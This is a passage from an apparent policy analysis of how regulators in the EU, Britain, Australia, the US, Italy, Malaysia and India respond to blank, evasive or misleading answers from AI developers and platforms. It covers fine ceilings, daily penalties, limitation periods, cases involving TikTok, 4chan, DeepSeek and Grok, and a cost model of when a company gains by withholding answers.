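The department did review 32 companies itself and found one problem. DLA Piper reports that the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help deciding whether companies had broken the law. It has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities.

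The city could infer more from an employer's silence if it made every large employer publish either an audit or a signed statement, with reasons, that it uses no covered tool. AI regulators can similarly ask a named developer which of its models the rules cover and why it thinks they don't cover the rest.

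## What can a regulator do about a blank or evasive answer?

A regulator can try to make the developer fill in a blank answer rather than guess what it conceals. It can first send a letter and, in some countries, can eventually take the product off the market.

| Step, from mild to severe | Who can take it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency letter | Any regulator | It lists the missing answers and sets a date. It needs no special power |
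| Second, binding request | The AI Office, for AI systems | It follows a simple request that the company ignored or half answered. Article 91 requests about models already require an answer |
| Formal warning | eSafety | It records a breach without a penalty, as with Google in 2023 |
| Publication of the failure | eSafety and Ofcom | Customers, investors and journalists learn that the company didn't answer properly |
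| Fine | The Commission and Ofcom; eSafety needs a court if the company won't pay | The company pays once for the breach |
| Daily penalty | Ofcom; the AI Office, for AI systems | The cost grows until the company answers |
| Criminal liability of managers | British prosecutors | Senior managers can answer personally for a company that doesn't comply with an information notice |
| Restriction of the product | The Commission; Ofcom, through a court | The company loses some or all of its market |

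In Britain, a court can order other businesses, such as advertisers and payment firms, to stop working with a service, according to Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally needs a court order to make a company answer, and a company that defies the order risks punishment for contempt.

Regulators can skip steps. Article 101 of the AI Act, for example, doesn't require the Commission to send a deficiency letter before it starts proceedings.

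### How much can the EU fine a developer?

If a developer gives a bad answer about a model, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher one for developers with turnover above €500 million. The 7% maximum cited in some press reports is for AI practices that the Act bans outright, such as apps that create fake nude pictures of real people. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum for those practices as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

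The penalties for bad answers about AI systems, such as chatbots, are lower, and oddly, a company can face a larger fine for not answering at all. Mondaq gives the maximum for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer as €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The July 2026 amendments, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), set a maximum of €15 million or 3% for failing to comply with a binding request. A large company that ignores a binding request about its chatbot therefore risks three times as much as one that sends a misleading reply, which gives it a reason to write something, however poor. Article 101 treats silence and bad answers about models alike.

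### Can the Commission charge by the day?

The Commission probably can't impose a daily penalty on a developer that doesn't respond. Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when "fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but the article's opening sentence allows only fines, and nothing in it sets a daily rate or explains what would trigger one. The July 2026 procedural rules also mention periodic penalty payments, in the articles on time limits, but procedural rules can't create a penalty that the Act doesn't contain.

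The amendments on AI systems are much clearer than Article 101. They list seven things that daily payments can enforce, including a reply to a binding information request, and they cap those payments. The same legislators did not add such a list to Article 101.

The ceiling, 5% of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day, is also ambiguous. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, 5% of average daily turnover is about €274,000 a day. Read literally, the second half of the phrase would allow 5% of a whole year's turnover, or €100 million, every day, though a court would surely choose the smaller figure.

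For models, the nearest substitute is the requirement that the Commission consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine. A developer that stays silent for six months can expect to pay more than one that answers after a week, but the maximum fine is the same.

The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under the European Commission's *Article 93*, and can fine it for not complying. The article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", so a developer that refuses to explain how it tests its safeguards could in principle lose access to the EU market. The Commission would probably test the model itself first, because a recall would be hard to justify without evidence about the model.

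### How an EU case would run

Under its July 2026 procedural rules, the European Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response before it can impose a fine. It may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. Neither the Act nor the rules set a minimum time for answering the original request.

A developer that sends an unusable file and doesn't fix it is in much the same position as one that sent nothing. A usable file counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, so a reply sent late on the last evening could miss the deadline.

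The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, but each further request in the investigation restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a developer sent a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission would have until October 2031 to fine it. A further request in September 2031 would extend that to September 2036. More requests couldn't extend it beyond October 2036, though time spent in court doesn't count toward the limit. If a breach continues, the five years start only when it ends, so they may never start for a developer that never answers.

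Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A blank answer can amount to the breach, but officials would need other evidence of the risk. A developer might also challenge the power itself, because it appears in the Commission's own procedural rules and Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures.

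### Maximum penalties elsewhere

| Authority | Maximum for a company that doesn't answer properly |
|---|---|
| European Commission, on models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| eSafety | A$825,000 a day, according to its warning to makers of AI companions |
| FTC, for a section 6(b) order | About $700 a day, starting 30 days after it notifies the company of the failure |
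| A proposed US AI safety board | $250,000 per violation per day |

The last figure comes from a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A company that ignored a section 6(b) order for a year would owe roughly $250,000, about as much as the bill would allow for one day. The FTC's daily penalty is trivial to a large developer, so the agency's real threat is a court order.

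The Australian maximum is less certain than it appears in the table. Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, put the penalties for not responding at up to A$49.5 million. That is also the maximum for disobeying a direction to follow the industry codes, so they may have taken the figure from that penalty. In the X Corp case, the two sides agreed on a single maximum for the whole breach, not one for each day.

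### What regulators have done

| Case | What was wrong with the answer | What the authority did | What prompted the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Britain, 2024 | Inaccurate figures | Fined it £1.875 million | The answer |
| 4chan, Britain, 2025 | There was none | Fined it £20,000, plus £6,000 in daily penalties | The missing answer |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | It denied that EU law applied | Blocked the use of Italians' data | Both the answer and the use of data |
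| Grok, Malaysia, January 2026 | It described a way for users to report images | Blocked Grok for 12 days | Mainly the harm |
| Grok, India, January 2026 | It was long but lacked specifics | Asked again and threatened X's legal protection | Both, with no penalty |

Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving it inaccurate data and correcting it slowly, not for any fault in the parental controls the data described. Ofcom had asked how many people used those controls. TikTok replied in September 2023 and admitted in December that its figures were wrong, more than three weeks after it found out, according to Ofcom's *TikTok fined £1.875m for providing inaccurate data on safety controls*. Ofcom had to cut the figures from a report for parents at a late stage, and it received correct but partial data in March 2024. The fine would have been £2.5 million, but Ofcom reduced it by 25% because TikTok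 accepted its findings.

4chan, an American discussion board, ignored two requests from Ofcom, one for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and one for its worldwide revenue. It then sued Ofcom in an American court, according to Katten's *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom added £100 a day to 4chan's fine for up to 60 days, and later confirmed that it had imposed the full £6,000.

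In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000 for breaching the underlying duties, including £450,000 for not having effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. These fines were 20 times what 4chan had been fined for not responding. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025, since updated) lists them. Because the maximum fine depends on revenue, a company that won't disclose its revenue also makes it harder for Ofcom to work out how much it can fine.

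Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster. On 30 January 2025 it received a reply from the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, found it "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered them the same day to stop processing Italian users' data, according to Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The companies had said they didn't operate in Italy. Romano explains that the authority treated the vague, uncooperative reply as a breach of the duty to cooperate under EU data protection law, and also found faults in DeepSeek's privacy policies, such as the lack of an Italian version. The AI Office would have to use the AI Act's rules instead, but the decision is a rare example of an authority treating an AI company's vague answer as unlawful in itself.

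The two Grok cases began when people used xAI's chatbot, which is available through X, to make sexual images of women and children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices on 3 and 8 January 2026. X's replies discussed only a tool for users to report images and ignored the risks in the AI's design, according to The Vibes' *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok*. The notices demanded technical safeguards as well as answers, so they were closer to an order to act than to an information request.

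Malaysia might well have blocked Grok whatever X wrote. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reports that Indonesia had blocked it a day earlier, citing the harm. *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (Newswav) reports that Malaysia restored access on 23 January, two days after X confirmed at a meeting that it had put the safeguards in place. Malaysia relied on the company's explanations and "initial confirmations", and promised to keep monitoring.

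India asked X for information again after receiving a reply that government sources called detailed but not adequate, according to ThePrint's *Reply not adequate* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *India Cautiously Locks Horns With X Over Grok Undressing Controversy* reports that the reply listed X's policies on removing content but included no summary of what X had removed and no plan for technical safeguards. Telangana Today's *Grok AI row* (2026) reports that the government warned X it could lose its "safe harbour", which protects platforms from legal liability for users' posts. Within days, officials had figures of about 3,500 blocked items and more than 600 deleted accounts, according to government sources cited in Deccan Herald's *Grok AI obscene content*.

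In all three AI cases, the authority was worried about how the product was affecting people, and the poor answer added to that worry. Ofcom imposed both of the penalties that were purely for answers, and neither involved an AI model.

### When does withholding an answer pay?

A developer that cares only about money will withhold an answer when:

benefit of withholding > chance of detection × penalty

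Suppose the developer that sells Alder has a turnover of €2 billion, and a truthful answer about its safeguards would delay a product, costing the developer €20 million. The maximum EU fine is 3% of turnover, or €60 million. If the developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined the full amount, withholding the answer has an expected cost of €15 million, which is less than the cost of answering truthfully. Withholding becomes the more expensive choice once that chance exceeds one in three.

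The next table assumes that withholding is always worth 1% of turnover, and compares a fixed fine with a share of turnover.

| Turnover | Benefit of withholding | Chance of detection needed, fixed €15 million fine | Chance needed, 3% fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €1 million | 7% | 33% |
| €500 million | €5 million | 33% | 33% |
| €1 billion | €10 million | 67% | 33% |
| €2 billion | €20 million | Even certainty isn't enough | 33% |
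| €20 billion | €200 million | Even certainty isn't enough | 33% |

A fixed fine is harsh on small companies and hardly matters to large ones. Article 101 uses the higher of €15 million and a percentage of revenue, which avoids the worst results of using either alone. It works less well for a start-up with little revenue and rich investors. If the company has sales of €20 million and is about to raise €1 billion, hiding a bad test result could be worth far more than €15 million.

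These are also maximums, and actual fines for bad answers can be very small. Ofcom fined the company Tapnet £2,000 over an information request.

The same arithmetic suggests that a misleading answer should carry a larger fine than a blank one. Officials will almost certainly notice a blank, so a fine of just over €20 million would deter the developer in the example. If officials detect only one in four misleading answers, the fine for those would have to exceed €80 million, which is above the legal maximum for that developer. The EU's penalties for AI systems instead set a higher maximum fine for failing to answer than for giving a misleading answer.

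The Commission can't raise the 3% limit on fines, but it can make detection more likely by checking answers against logs, whistleblower reports and its own tests. In the example, doubling the chance of detection from one in four to one in two would deter the developer as much as doubling the fine.

### Do fines come too late?

An AI developer could replace a model in the time it takes to penalise an inadequate answer. Ofcom fined 4chan six months after its first request and TikTok more than ten months after the inaccurate reply, and X Corp's penalty took over three years. The Commission isn't obviously faster. It inspected the Irish premises of the shopping platform Temu in December 2025 under its foreign subsidies law, but by the end of July it had reached only a preliminary view that Temu had failed to comply with several requests for information (Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius, 2026).

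A fine three years away still has about 75% of its deterrent force if the company discounts future costs by 10% a year. Delay does more harm by leaving officials without the information in the meantime, and a late fine can't make up for that. They need quicker steps, such as a deficiency letter within days, a daily penalty where the law allows one, or a test of the model. Italy and Malaysia acted within days, but acting quickly also makes it easier to punish a company for a misunderstanding.

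### Do large fines make the answers worse?

A company that faces a €60 million fine will have lawyers check its answers, and they may replace specific statements with vague ones because any specific statement might turn out to be wrong. For example, "We think the filter misses about 5% of attacks" may become "our filters perform well". The developer is responsible for what its lawyers send, which discourages false answers but not vague ones.

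Regulators can make vagueness risky too. If officials ask for a percentage and treat an answer without one as incomplete, a careful lawyer has to get the number. Companies also need to know that an honest estimate is safe. Article 101 penalties apply only to intentional or negligent breaches, so a developer that labels a figure as an estimate and explains how it was reached should face little risk if the figure proves wrong. The Commission could say so in guidance.

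A developer's engineers may answer more frankly in informal talks. Mätzler describes the Commission's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. But officials still need a formal answer they can hold the company to.

### Does cheap correction invite a poor first reply?

If a company can fix a poor reply without penalty after the deficiency letter arrives, it has little reason to try hard the first time. It gains a few weeks and learns which gaps officials noticed. X Corp filled many of its gaps within weeks and still had to pay close to the maximum penalty, which removes much of the incentive to send a poor first reply. In the EU's merger cases, too, a later correction didn't undo the breach.

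But a company also needs a reason to report a mistake that nobody has noticed. Suppose a developer finds an error in its reply and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that officials will find it too. If it keeps quiet, it will pay a quarter of the fine on average, so reporting the error saves money only if doing so cuts the fine by more than 75%. Ofcom gave "significant weight" to TikTok's decision to report its own error but didn't quantify that weight, and the 25% discount was for settling.

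A regulator could publish a policy of large penalty reductions for errors that a company reports before anyone asks, and small or no reductions for gaps it fills after a deficiency letter. The reduction would have to shrink with each week the company waits. Otherwise a developer could mislead officials until its product was on sale, then confess and still receive the full reduction.
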